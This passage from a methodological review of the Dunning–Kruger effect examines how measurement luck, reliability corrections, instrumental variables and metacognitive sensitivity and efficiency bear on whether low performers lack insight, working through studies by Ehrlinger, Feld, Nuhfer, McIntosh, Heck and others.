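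A researcher can also calculate the gap from the first test and plot it against the score on the second. Students who are 10 points apart on the second test again differ by 6 points in skill, but there is no reason for their luck on the first test to differ. If the true slope is 0, the gap doesn't change, and the method gives 0. If the true slope is −0.5, the gap falls by 3 points over those 6 points of skill. But the researcher divides the 3 points by the full 10 points of score, 4 of which are luck on the second test, and gets −0.30, which is less steep than the true slope.

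Economists avoid this shortfall by using the second test as an instrument, a second measure of skill that removes the effect of luck in the first. Students who are 10 points apart on the second test are only 6 points apart, on average, on the first, since skill is all that the two scores share. The 3-point fall in the gap belongs with those 6 points. In symbols,

slope = Cov(gap, second score) / Cov(first score, second score) = (−0.5 × 60) / 60 = −0.5

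| Method | True slope 0 | True slope −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One test for everything | −0.40 | −0.70 |
| Slope of the gap, divided by reliability | −0.67 | −1.17 |
| Slope of the guesses, divided by reliability, minus 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Gap from the first test, read against the second | 0 | −0.30 |
| Second test as an instrument | 0 | −0.50 |

### Krueger and Mueller's second test

According to Feld and colleagues, Krueger and Mueller used one test to measure skill and another to calculate overestimation, and found no evidence of a Dunning–Kruger effect. According to the abstract of their paper, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, removing either regression or the better-than-average effect eliminated the asymmetry between the errors of low and high scorers.

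The researchers also measured metacognition, the insight that low scorers are said to lack. If poor metacognition makes low scorers overestimate themselves, then a measure of it should account for at least part of the link between low scores and large errors. None of the measures they tried did. High scorers did worse than low scorers in one respect, as they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of how other people had done when they ranked themselves within the group.

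The missing slope is weaker evidence against the effect on the difficult test than on the easy one. People's scores on two occasions correlated at 0.17 for the difficult test and 0.56 for the easy one. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, plotting the gap against a second score shrinks a true slope in proportion to that correlation. A true slope of −0.5 would have shown up as about −0.09 on the difficult test and −0.28 on the easy one. A slope of −0.09 is very hard to tell from zero without a huge sample, so the result from the difficult test is nearly worthless as evidence against the effect. The easy test had a better chance of detecting the effect.

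Unreliable tests also distort the original plot. With a reliability of 0.17, the shared-axis plot would slope at −0.83 even if skilled and unskilled people were equally overconfident. Using the second score as an instrument would have been the right method in principle, but it requires dividing by the covariance between the two tests. When that covariance is close to zero, a small sampling error can change the estimate enormously.

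### The dispute over the reliability correction

Kruger and Dunning replied that luck in the test could explain only part of the errors. Ehrlinger and colleagues later tested this claim with a real exam. Of 238 students on a psychology course, 124 guessed their marks just after finishing an exam with 22 multiple-choice questions and three short essays, worth 40 marks in all. The class sat a second exam five weeks later. Marks on the two exams correlated at .50, and the researchers took this as the exam's reliability.

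After the correction, the bottom quarter's overestimate fell from 8.4 marks to 7.2, and the top quarter's underestimate fell from 1.7 to 0.2. For percentile ranks, the correction took only about 5 points off an overestimate of 49. Dunning later wrote that correcting for unreliability had "only a negligible impact" on how far the bottom performers overestimated themselves (quoted in Replication Index).

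Feld and colleagues reject this correction. They write that Ehrlinger's team divided the slope of the gap against the score by the reliability, which only increases the bias. That would be a mistake, as the example shows. But according to the 2008 paper, Ehrlinger and colleagues divided the slope of the students' guesses, which gives the right answer in the example. Their results fit this too, because dividing the slope of the gap would have increased the low scorers' overestimate.

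A better reason for caution is that the students guessed after the exam, when they already knew some of their luck. Known luck moves the guess and the score in the same direction, so guesses seem to follow skill more closely than they do, and dividing by the reliability exaggerates this further. If the students in the example knew half their luck, the method would turn a true slope of −0.5 into −0.17 and a true slope of 0 into +0.33. An instrument avoids this problem because luck on the first test, known or not, is unrelated to the score on the second. The second exam may also have covered different material, in which case a correlation of .50 understates the first exam's reliability and makes the correction too strong. Both problems would hide a Dunning–Kruger pattern, so neither can explain why one remained after the correction.

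The figure of 7.2 marks has a different weakness. It seems to come from reading the corrected line at about the score that the bottom quarter got, so it applies to students whose lasting skill is worth 22 marks out of 40. Most of the students in the bottom quarter were probably better than that. They averaged 22.2 when the class averaged 28.5, and if half of the variation in marks is luck, we should expect half of that gap to be luck too. Their skill would then be worth about 25.4 marks. They guessed 30.4, so they overestimated their skill by about 5 marks, in a class where the average student guessed 3.5 marks too high.

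The same sum for the top quarter puts its skill at about 31.7 marks. Its average guess was 32.9, so these students overestimated their skill slightly, although they had underestimated their marks. Between the two end groups, the slope of the gap goes from about −0.80 before the correction to −0.60 after it. That is a noticeable change, and a good deal of slope is left. (The students were asked about their marks, and as predictions of a mark the low scorers' guesses were still 8 marks too high.)

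The correction made less difference at a debating tournament, where Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 58 debaters after each round to guess the score the judge had given them. Nobody learned the results until the preliminary rounds were over. Combined over all six of those rounds, the judges' scores had a reliability of .85, so the correction had little luck to remove. It lowered the weakest debaters' overestimate from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale where nearly all scores fall between 22 and 27. However, the paper also reports that this group guessed 24.9 on average and scored 23.8, an overestimate of only 1.1 points, and doesn't explain the difference.

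### Predicting an economics exam

Feld and colleagues studied 89 economics students in a second-year course at Maastricht University. Four weeks before the exam, the students predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10. Anyone who came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for two €20 vouchers. The analysis covers the 67 students with a prediction, an exam grade and a first-year grade average. The average student predicted 7.07 and got 6.45.

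The researchers used the first-year average, which combined about eight grades, as an instrument. It predicted the exam well. Students whose first-year averages were one point apart were 0.86 of a point apart on the exam. The last of the first-year grades came eight months before the exam, so a cold or a noisy neighbour on exam day couldn't have affected both measures.

When the exam grade measured both skill and performance, overestimation fell by 0.77 of a point for each extra point of grade; with the instrument, it fell by 0.60. The corrected slope has a standard error of 0.07, so it is far from zero, and the difference between the two slopes is also statistically significant. By the equation in the paper's results table, a student at the 10th percentile of skill would be overconfident by about 1.8 grade points, and one at the 90th would be underconfident by 0.2. The paper's text gives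 1.41 for the weaker student, which doesn't follow from that equation.

According to the bias formula from the same paper, a change in slope from −0.60 to −0.77 implies that luck made up about 42 percent of the variance in grades. If skilled and unskilled students had been equally overconfident, that much luck would have produced a slope of −0.42. The measured slope of −0.77 was much steeper, so luck on the exam can't be the whole explanation.

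Using an instrument requires assuming that it is linked to the gap only through skill. But good luck in the first year may have made some students more confident. Feld and colleagues point out that this would make the corrected slope too flat, so they treat −0.60 as a lower bound on the strength of the effect. They also think the bias is small, since luck largely averages out over eight courses.

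Their method is limited because it counts as skill only what the exam shares with the first-year average, which is general ability at economics and at exams. Some students may also have had a particular talent for this course or worked unusually hard in the last four weeks, and the method treats both as luck. That seems reasonable for the hard work, which they hadn't yet done when they made their predictions, but less so for the talent, which is part of the skill the exam was meant to measure.

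The sample was also small, and 14 of the 89 students did not fill in the questionnaire because they were absent that day or had left the course. If these students were mostly weak and knew it, the study is missing the people most likely to contradict its findings.

Dunning correctly cites the result as proof that the effect survives when researchers don't use the same test twice. McIntosh and Della Sala cite it because the pattern got weaker, which they are also right to take as confirmation that using one score twice had inflated it.

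### Novices and professors

Nuhfer and colleagues grouped their 1,154 participants by academic rank instead of test score. The 448 first- and second-year undergraduates counted as novices and the 69 professors as experts, with older undergraduates and graduate students in between. Everyone took a 25-question science literacy test that required reasoning about evidence rather than recalling scientific facts. They had also rated how well they could answer each question.

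On average, the novices overestimated their scores by 2.1 percentage points and the professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. Both average errors are small, but the professors' individual errors clustered more tightly around zero. When the researchers sorted the same people into quarters by test score, the lines for self-assessment and actual score crossed as usual.

Academic rank doesn't depend on lucky guesses on a science quiz, so luck can't produce a slope here. But the study's own simulation shows that an average error near zero proves little. The simulation assigned random scores and random self-ratings to invented people of each rank, and the average error at every rank was again close to zero. The simulated professors, though, scored no better than the first-years. The real professors scored much better, and their self-ratings must have been higher by nearly as much, which random numbers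 wouldn't produce.

Grouping by rank is a rough way of using rank as an instrument. The slope is the change in average error between two ranks, divided by the change in average score. The published averages imply that the undergraduates scored about 72 percent, and the graduate students and professors together about 86. The average error changed by 4.5 points from novices to professors. If their scores differed by 14 points or more, the slope would be about −0.3 or flatter. That effect is much weaker than the one in Maastricht, but it isn't obviously zero. Some of it may arise because, as Nuhfer and colleagues point out, a professor who scores 90 has little room to overestimate that score.

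Rank is a poor instrument, however, because it may affect confidence directly. Professors have had their work reviewed for years, and may have learned to judge themselves, or to sound modest, independently of how they reason about evidence. Another grouping of the same participants shows how much this can matter. Undergraduates whose first language was English scored 73.8 percent and overestimated themselves by 2.3 points, while the other undergraduates scored 63.5 percent and underestimated themselves by 1.8 points. Using first language as the instrument gives a slope of +0.4, the reverse of a Dunning–Kruger effect. Presumably working in a second language lowers people's confidence as well as their scores. Nuhfer and colleagues note a slight "reverse Dunning-Kruger Effect" in these groups but consider the differences too small to interpret.

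Academic rank is also a coarse measure of skill. About 11 percent of the novices scored in the top quarter, while roughly 25 percent of the professors scored below it. The claim about unskilled people concerns the weakest first-years, but an average over all 448 novices also includes some very capable ones.

Dunning objects that Nuhfer and colleagues collected detailed self-ratings but then "lumped participants into crude categories" by the size of their error, which he says hid much of the information and limited what they could find. They classed an error of up to 10 points as good self-assessment and an error of more than 20 as inadequate. Only 5.3 percent of the participants overestimated themselves by more than 30 points, and the researchers conclude that few people deserve to be called unskilled and unaware of it.

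The objection counts strongly against that conclusion. On a scale that stops at 100, nobody who scores 70 or more can overestimate their score by more than 30 points, and the average score was 73.6. So the group in which 5.3 percent overestimated by that much included many people who could not have. The share among low scorers must be higher.

In an essay on Social Science Space, Gaze reports that nearly 80 percent of the unskilled students were "fairly good" at estimating their ability, and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated it. This leaves about one in six who significantly overestimated it, or roughly four for every one who significantly underestimated it. The same imbalance would appear if students at every skill level were equally uncertain of their ability, because people near the bottom of a scale have more room to guess too high than too low.

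Dunning's objection to the categories doesn't apply to the averages by rank, because the researchers calculated those from everyone's exact errors.

### Students who don't try

A low score can also come from someone who clicked through the test without reading it. Nuhfer and Fleisher estimate that at least 90 percent of their 11,229 participants took the science literacy test seriously, but that nearly all of those who grossly overestimated themselves could have been guessing at random. They argue that such guessing magnifies the apparent effect.

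If they are right, some of the worst cases of overconfidence on such plots are people whose skill nobody has measured. Their study took both the score and the self-estimate from one sitting, so it can't show who these people were. A separate measure such as grade average might, because a bored student who rushed through an ungraded quiz could still have a respectable average, while a weak student would have a poor one. Careless rushing should be much less of a problem in Maastricht, where the score was an exam grade that students needed to pass a course.

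### Eighteen tests in childhood

Combining enough tests can make the effect of luck on measured skill small without an instrument. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used data from a study that has followed people born in Britain in a single week of 1970. For 4,429 of them, they combined up to 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of cognitive ability. They measured self-assessment with seven questions asked at ages 10 and 16, such as whether the children were good at mathematics and whether "I am clever" applied to them.

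Averaging removes much of the luck. If the 18 tests were parallel and each had a reliability of only 0.6, their average would have a reliability of 0.96, and luck alone would give a slope of about −0.04. These tests covered different subjects at different ages, so the true reliability is probably lower, but luck on the day can't explain much of the result.

The two measures correlated at 0.50, and the familiar pattern appeared, with people in the bottom quarter rating themselves above their ability and people in the top quarter rating themselves below it. Because Adamecz and colleagues had converted both measures to standard units, the slope of the gap is 0.50 − 1, or −0.50.

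This isn't a fully separate measure of skill, because the same composite is used both to sort people and to calculate the gap between self-rating and ability. Any luck left in the composite therefore affects both axes. Converting to standard units also makes self-ratings exactly as spread out as ability and the average gap zero, so the data can't show whether these children overrated themselves in general. The children also weren't asked to guess their scores on the 18 tests, and a ten-year-old who says "I am clever" may be comparing herself only with her classmates.

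Adamecz and colleagues also found that self-ratings rose more steeply with ability among more able people. In their equation, each additional unit of ability raises self-ratings by about 0.3 units for people one standard deviation below average ability, and by about 0.8 for people one standard deviation above it. Neither equal uncertainty nor a shared bias would produce this curve. The self-rating scale may have contributed to it, though, because a child who answers "no" to every question can't score any lower. The lowest self-rating is 2.4 standard deviations below the average, while the lowest ability is 4.1 below.

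### Why the surviving slope has no name on it

Here are the slopes side by side. The psychology exam slopes come from the two end groups, and the academic rank slope is a rough upper limit on the steepness.

| Study | Second measure of skill | With one measure | With the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* | a second test | lopsided errors | no effect found |
| Ehrlinger and colleagues, psychology exam | a second exam, used to estimate reliability | −0.80 | −0.60 |
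| Feld and colleagues | first-year grade average | −0.77 | −0.60 |
| Nuhfer and colleagues | academic rank | usual crossing lines | −0.3 or flatter |
| Adamecz and colleagues | none, but 18 tests in one measure | −0.50 | – |

The 2022 experiment by McIntosh and colleagues is one of several studies that still found the pattern when skill was measured with a separate test. The one study that clearly failed to find it used tests with low retest correlations. It is therefore fair to say that less skilled people usually do overestimate their skill by more, and that the ordinary plot exaggerates how much more.

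Dunning treats the pattern's survival as an answer to the objection that it reflects regression to the mean, but it answers only the part about luck in the score. As McIntosh and Della Sala reply, an imperfect correlation between people's guesses and their skill produces regression however precisely a researcher measures skill.

In the Maastricht data, after the correction, the students' predictions rose by only 0.4 of a grade point for each point of skill. But the predictions were also much less spread out than the grades, with a standard deviation of 0.86 against 2.01. If luck made up 42 percent of the variance in grades, the standard deviation of skill was about 1.5, and the correlation between prediction and skill was about 0.4 × 1.5 / 0.86, or 0.7. These students had a fairly good idea of where they stood, even though they predicted grades close to 7.

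It is sensible for students who are unsure of their skill to make predictions closer to the average. If their information about their skill correlates with it at 0.7, their best predictions rise by 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5, for each point of skill. Their overestimation (prediction minus skill) would then have a slope of about −0.5 against skill, even if the weakest students were as well informed as the rest. The slope for the real students was −0.6.

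## Whether one overall guess measures self-knowledge

Averaging a student's grades over eight courses gives a better measure of skill, but the gap also depends on the student's guess. The economics students in Maastricht each made one guess, and psychologists often treat such a guess as a measure of how well people know themselves.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a multiple-choice quiz about the virus and asked them to rate their knowledge of it out of 10. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. The bottom quarter got about 35 percent of the questions right and the top quarter about 55 percent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7. If a rating of 7 is read as 70 percent, the bottom quarter overestimated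 their knowledge by about 35 points and the top quarter by about 15, which is the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern. But the visitors had also rated how certain they were of each answer, and the poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best. This suggests that the poorest performers had noticed their ignorance, even though their overall ratings didn't show it.

### What goes into a guess

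To rank themselves in a class, students have to judge their own answers, judge how everyone else did, and turn the result into a number. A mistake at any of these steps changes the gap between self-assessment and score. Ehrlinger's low scorers thought their marks were below average and still ranked themselves above the middle, so something besides their view of their own answers affected the rank. The hospital visitors may have chosen 7 out of 10 because they felt fairly well informed, not because they expected to score 70 percent on a hard quiz.

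An exact guess may also be lucky. If everyone in a class guesses 14 out of 20, the students who happen to score 14 look perfectly self-aware.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives a contrasting example. A woman gets 60 percent of the questions right on a general knowledge test. She says she is 90 percent sure of every right answer and 80 percent sure of every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86 percent, so she overestimates herself by 26 points, yet her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a man with the same score says he is 60 percent sure of every answer. His average confidence matches his score, but his ratings don't separate his right answers from his wrong ones at all. On the usual plot, he would seem to have better self-knowledge than she does.

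Fleming and Lau conclude that a single rating can't separate a general tendency to give high ratings from an inability to tell good performance from bad. Someone who rates themselves well above their score may not notice their mistakes, or may just dislike giving themselves a low mark.

### Score, rank or ability, before or after

Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call a judgement of a single answer "local" and a judgement of a whole test or ability "global". People can make either kind before or after the task. In a 1979 classroom example, the psychologist Flavell described children who studied some material until they said they were ready. The older children usually recalled it perfectly, but the younger ones usually did not.

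Before a test, people can base their guesses only on what they already believe about themselves and about tests of that kind. Afterwards, they also know how the questions went, so we might expect their guesses to follow the scores more closely. We might also expect guesses about the test itself to follow the scores more closely than guesses about general ability.

Several studies allow a rough comparison. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their mark just after a course quiz. McIntosh and colleagues asked 151 students and graduates to estimate their rank and score after a set of pattern puzzles. Heck, Brown and Chabris (2024), in *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, tested social and general intelligence in two online studies with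 927 people in all. In the second study, 422 people estimated after each test how many questions they had got right. They also said whether they were more intelligent, and more socially skilled, than the average person.

| Self-estimate | Source | Correlation with test result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, straight after a quiz | Coutinho and colleagues | .49 |
| Score, after the puzzles | McIntosh and colleagues | .47 |
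| Rank, after the puzzles | McIntosh and colleagues | .43 |
| Questions right, after each intelligence test | Heck and colleagues | .35 |
| Questions right, after each social test | Heck and colleagues | .14 |
| "More intelligent than the average person" | Heck and colleagues | −.04 |
| "Better social skills than the average person" | Heck and colleagues | −.37 |

Questions about general ability produced the least accurate self-assessments. In the online study, people estimated their test scores somewhat accurately, but the same people did not accurately compare themselves with the average person. A researcher who had asked only about general ability would have concluded that these people knew nothing about their own intelligence.

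It is harder to tell whether the timing of the guess matters. The Maastricht students predicted their grades four weeks before the exam, and the slopes and spreads from that study imply a correlation of about .54 between prediction and grade. That is no lower than the .49 for students who had just finished their quiz. But the courses and students were different, so this comparison can't show how much taking the test first improves the guess.

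In the puzzle study, people's guesses of their rank and their score tracked performance about equally well but produced different plots. On average, people ranked themselves at 58 out of 100, which was slightly too high, so the largest errors were among the lowest scorers, as at Cornell. Their average guess for their score was 62, on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect), but the true average was 77.5, and the largest errors were underestimates among the highest scorers. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that people had not allowed for how much they improved with practice. The lopsided shape of the plot can therefore reverse between two questions that the same people answer one after the other.

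### People who claim to be socially skilled

The last row of the table is unusual because its correlation is clearly negative. Heck and colleagues first came across a negative correlation (−.26) in a study of 505 people, then designed the study of 422 people to check it.

Two studies measured social intelligence with three tests. Participants interpreted what moving shapes were doing in short films, identified emotions from pictures of faces, and worked out what a person in a written scenario would feel. They also rated their agreement with the statement "I have better social skills than the average person" from 1 to 5. Those who agreed scored 5 percentage points lower than everyone else in the first study and 10 points lower in the second. In both studies, only about a third of those who agreed scored above the median.

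This result doesn't depend on subtracting scores from guesses, and regression to the mean can't produce it. Luck and noise can flatten a rising line of self-estimates, and a shared bias can shift the whole line up or down, but none of them can make it slope downward.

So noise and a shared bias can't fully explain this result. Neither can a simple lack of insight, because people who know nothing about their social skill should rate themselves about equally whatever their actual skill. Heck and colleagues say their data neither support nor contradict the dual-burden account. They suggest that people define social skill in their own way, so a talkative person may claim it without being good at reading faces. Socially intelligent people may also know that it is better to sound modest.

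Careless answers could explain part of the result. Heck and colleagues point out that inattentive people would do badly on every test in an online session. If they also tended to agree with flattering statements, the correlation between claimed social skill and social test scores would turn negative. In the second study, people who claimed social skill also did worse on vocabulary (−.26) and abstract reasoning (−.28), which have little to do with reading emotions. People's ratings of their own intelligence were unrelated to their intelligence scores, although a meta-analysis that Heck and colleagues cite puts that correlation at about .33. Something may have lowered the correlations for both intelligence and social skill in this group. The negative correlation for social skill remained after adjusting for intelligence scores and estimated test scores, but it shrank to −.21.

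### Sensitivity, efficiency and bias

Researchers can learn more by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Fleming and Lau distinguish three things these ratings can measure.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The woman in their example has high sensitivity, and the man who is always 60 percent sure has none. Metacognitive bias is a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. McIntosh and colleagues calculate it as

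bias = (average confidence when right + average confidence when wrong) / 2

Both averages count equally, because otherwise people who got more answers right would get a higher figure for that reason alone.

Sensitivity depends on how well a person does the task. Someone who guessed on every two-choice puzzle would get about half of them right by chance and would have no way to tell which ones. A poor performer's confidence should therefore be less informative, even if they are as good as anyone at judging what they know.

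Metacognitive efficiency takes this into account. Researchers start with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well a person tells the right option from the wrong one. It is 0 for pure guessing and rises as the person's judgements become clearer relative to the noise in them. They then work out what d′ would produce the same confidence ratings in someone with perfect insight into their own evidence. This figure, called meta-d′, is the measure of sensitivity that McIntosh and colleagues used.

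efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an efficiency of 0.7. They lose 30 percent of the evidence behind their answers when they judge how confident to be.

This gives the dual-burden account a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, poor performers have less information about which of their answers are right. This would lower their sensitivity, and we should expect this to happen. In the strong version, they are also worse at using the information they have, which would lower their efficiency. McIntosh and colleagues read Kruger and Dunning's original account as the strong version.

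### A test with 138 puzzles

McIntosh and colleagues set out to measure all this in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. Their 151 participants were aged 18 to 50, and most were students at the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose one of two shapes to complete it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds, but they still had to choose.

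Everyone first solved 48 baseline puzzles to measure their skill. They then solved 90 test puzzles and rated their confidence after each one, from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain). Finally, they estimated how they would rank among 100 Edinburgh students on the test puzzles, and where their score fell between random guessing and a perfect score.

Skill on the baseline puzzles correlated at 0.75 with performance on the test puzzles, so the task measured something fairly stable. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared even though the researchers never used the same score twice. Baseline skill correlated with the gap on the test puzzles at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. The confidence ratings gave these correlations:

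| Measure | With performance on the test puzzles | With skill on the baseline puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Efficiency | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But there was no sign that they made worse use of what they knew, since neither correlation for efficiency differed reliably from zero. They were also less confident than good performers. The difference was large when people got a puzzle right, but when they got one wrong, they were about equally unsure at every level of performance.

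These results fit the weak version of the dual-burden account and contradict the popular idea that the least able people are the most confident. They don't settle whether poor performers' confidence was low enough. The worst performers did little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged about 2.3 out of 4, when an ideal rating would have been close to 1. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best performers gave about the same rating to puzzles they got wrong, so 2.3 may be how people express doubt on this scale. That is plausible, but a label such as "very uncertain" has no fixed probability, so nobody can check it against how often the person is right. Fleming and Lau point out that researchers can check a rating of 70 percent this way.

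### What drives the pattern

Even if poor performers have less insight, that may not be why they overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which divides a correlation into the routes by which one variable might affect another. In their model, skill could affect the gap by four routes: performance on the test puzzles, sensitivity, efficiency and bias. According to the dual-burden account, the last three should contribute to the negative correlation between skill and the gap.

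For rank, the total was −0.54. The route through performance contributed −0.69 and the metacognitive routes together contributed +0.15, so the metacognitive routes slightly weakened the pattern. For score, the full model's results were less clear, with −0.17 through performance and −0.12 through metacognition, neither reliably different from zero. After the researchers removed the weakest routes, as planned, performance contributed −0.45 and sensitivity +0.15.

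McIntosh and colleagues then tried models with performance as the only route and called their advantage "decisive". They judged this by the Akaike information criterion, which fell by 2,885 for rank and 1,433 for score. A lower figure means a better balance between fit and simplicity. But the criterion can only compare models of the same data, and the simpler models seem to have left the unused measures out of the data. The figure falls by roughly 1,300 to 1,450 for each measure dropped, regardless of which one, so most of the advantage probably comes from having fewer variables to account for.

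The planned analysis doesn't depend on that comparison, but it has a limitation of its own. Better insight should bring a guess closer to the truth, which lowers the gap for people who overestimate themselves and raises it for people who underestimate themselves. The path model allows sensitivity to push the gap in only one direction for everyone. On the score question, people guessed 15 points too low on average, so better insight should mostly have raised the gap. A positive route through sensitivity is then what we should expect if insight helps. (This explanation works less well for rank, where the average guess was slightly too high.)

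The large effect through performance is also partly arithmetic, because researchers calculate the gap by subtracting performance from people's guesses. Saying that performance drives the pattern is close to saying that people's guesses rise less than their scores do.

### Noise that a second test leaves in

McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that their separate baseline could not remove the noise in people's guesses. In their study, guesses of rank correlated with performance on the test puzzles at 0.43, and performance correlated with skill at 0.75. If guesses depend on skill only through performance, and everyone is equally unsure, guesses should correlate with skill at 0.43 × 0.75, or about 0.32. Skill should then correlate with the gap at about −0.40 if guesses are as spread out as actual ranks, and at about −0.65 if they are half as spread out. The observed correlation, −0.57, lies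 between the two, so noisy guesses could produce a correlation of this size without any special lack of insight among the least skilled.

This supports the noise-plus-bias account, but it doesn't refute the dual-burden account, though the registered report's title claims it does. Defenders of the dual-burden account can point out that poor performers had lower sensitivity. McIntosh and colleagues consider this uninteresting, because people who don't know the answers can't be expected to know which of their answers are right. But Kruger and Dunning made a similar point about grammar.

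Defenders can also question the measure of efficiency. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and found problems with all of them. Many depended on how well people did the task, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were retested. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports quite poor test-retest reliability for the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ at ordinary numbers of trials. Noise in the ratio would hide a real relation with performance. McIntosh and colleagues note that errors in measuring d′ also push the correlation downwards, because d′ is the denominator. Their study could therefore have missed a small advantage in efficiency for good performers, though it provides no evidence of one.

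The choice of task also matters, because people who can't solve a pattern puzzle may feel unsure, unlike people who follow a wrong rule for compound interest. McIntosh and colleagues regard wrong-rule cases as exceptions.

Their 2026 study used questions that invite more of these mistakes. A representative sample of 537 British adults judged 30 statements about viruses and probability as true or false, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The false statements included claims that antibiotics can kill viruses and that a coin that has landed on tails four times has an 80 percent chance of landing on heads next. People with less knowledge were again less confident (a correlation of 0.26 between knowledge and bias), and their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. So the result extends beyond students and abstract puzzles. But McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues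 averaged confidence over all 30 statements, which could hide the effect of a few tempting misconceptions.

### Confidence in the guess itself

Another approach is to ask people how much they trust their overall guess. Coutinho and colleagues had their students rate this from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (very confident). Psychologists call such a rating a second-order judgement because it is a judgement about another judgement.

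The quiz had 20 questions and counted for 10 percent of the course grade. On average, the bottom quarter of students scored 47 out of 100 and guessed 71, while the top quarter scored 89 and guessed 86. Coutinho and colleagues compared each student's confidence in their guess with the size of their error, ignoring whether the guess was too high or too low. Students with larger errors were less confident in the top quarter but more confident in the bottom quarter. The researchers concluded that low performers don't realise their estimates are biased, and that this supports the dual-burden account.

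A simpler explanation is that, in every quarter, students who guessed a higher mark were more confident in their guess. If two students both score 47, the one who guesses 85 is likely to be more confident than the one who guesses 60, and is also further from the truth. If two students both score 89, the one who guesses 88 is likely to be more confident than the one who guesses 75, but is closer to the truth. Confidence therefore went with larger errors in the bottom quarter, where almost everyone guessed too high, and with smaller errors in the top quarter, where a higher guess was usually more accurate.

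The reversal therefore doesn't show that low performers lack an ability that high performers have. Like the original plot, it depends on where the guesses lie relative to the scores. The groups still differ in how strongly guesses were related to confidence, with guesses accounting for 44 percent of the variation in confidence in the top quarter and 12 percent in the bottom quarter. But both the guesses and the confidence were self-reported, so this difference doesn't show which group was better informed.

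The bottom quarter was also less confident in its guesses overall, averaging 3.2 against 3.9 for the top quarter. Miller and Geraci, and later Händel and Fritzsche, had found the same difference. Coutinho and colleagues object that lower confidence doesn't show awareness of a particular error. A reanalysis of Händel and Fritzsche's data supports this objection, since low performers' confidence hardly changed with the accuracy of their guesses. Still, a student who guesses 71 and rates their confidence 3 out of 5 has expressed some doubt that the usual plot doesn't show.

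## Which pattern in the data would show poorer insight

The dual-burden account predicts that the gap between self-assessment and score will shrink as scores rise, but equal uncertainty among test-takers or luck in the test would also produce this pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a pattern that appears only if low scorers know less than other people about how they did.

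Researchers have looked for poorer insight among low scorers by plotting self-estimates (y) against test scores (x) and fitting a straight line, y = a + bx + e, where e is each person's distance from the line. If people at every score have equal insight, each extra point of score should raise the average self-estimate by the same amount, b, and individual self-estimates should scatter equally widely around the line. If low scorers have less insight, their self-estimates might be more scattered, or the line might curve, starting nearly flat and getting steeper as scores rise. Another approach is to model how people judge their own answers and test whether the model fits the data better when it assumes that low scorers judge theirs less well.

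### Tests for scatter and curvature

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, recommended the Glejser test for scatter and another test for curvature. In the Glejser test, the researcher fits the straight line, measures how far each person's guess lies from it in either direction, and correlates these distances with the scores. A negative correlation means that low scorers' guesses lie further from the line.

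The curvature test adds a squared term to the equation:

y = a + bx + cx² + e

The slope at score x is now b + 2cx. If c is positive, guesses rise more steeply with score at higher scores. The researcher checks whether c is reliably above zero and how much more of the variation in guesses the curve explains than the line did.

Gignac and Zajenkowski tried both tests on 929 people. The participants rated their own intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes, then took a matrices test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern. The usual plot by quarters showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern. But the Glejser correlation was only −0.05, and the relation between self-rated and tested intelligence was close to a straight line.

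Hiller thinks the even scatter came from how the researchers converted boxes into IQ scores. Box 23, for example, became an IQ of 150, although someone who marks it probably means "around the 90th percentile", which is an IQ of 119. If their tested IQ is 115.5, the conversion turns an error of 3.5 points into one of 34.5. The conversion inflates errors at the top and shrinks them at the bottom, so high scorers look no more accurate than low scorers.

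The conversion distorts the gap. *The Dunning Kruger of disproving Dunning Kruger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection and reads the averages off the original plot. The bottom quarter rated itself at an IQ of about 120 and tested at 84, while the top quarter rated itself at 130 and tested at 115, so even the top quarter overestimated itself. Hiller's table puts the two self-ratings at the 66th and 74th percentiles, while the test results were at the 14th and 84th. The bottom quarter then overestimates itself by about 52 percentile points and the top quarter underestimates itself by 10, much as at Cornell.

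But the Glejser test uses distances from the fitted line, not the gap. The conversion added five IQ points for every box, all the way along the scale, so it increased every distance by the same factor and left the correlation unchanged. Gignac and Zajenkowski report that the raw box numbers gave the same results, so the conversion can't have produced the even scatter.

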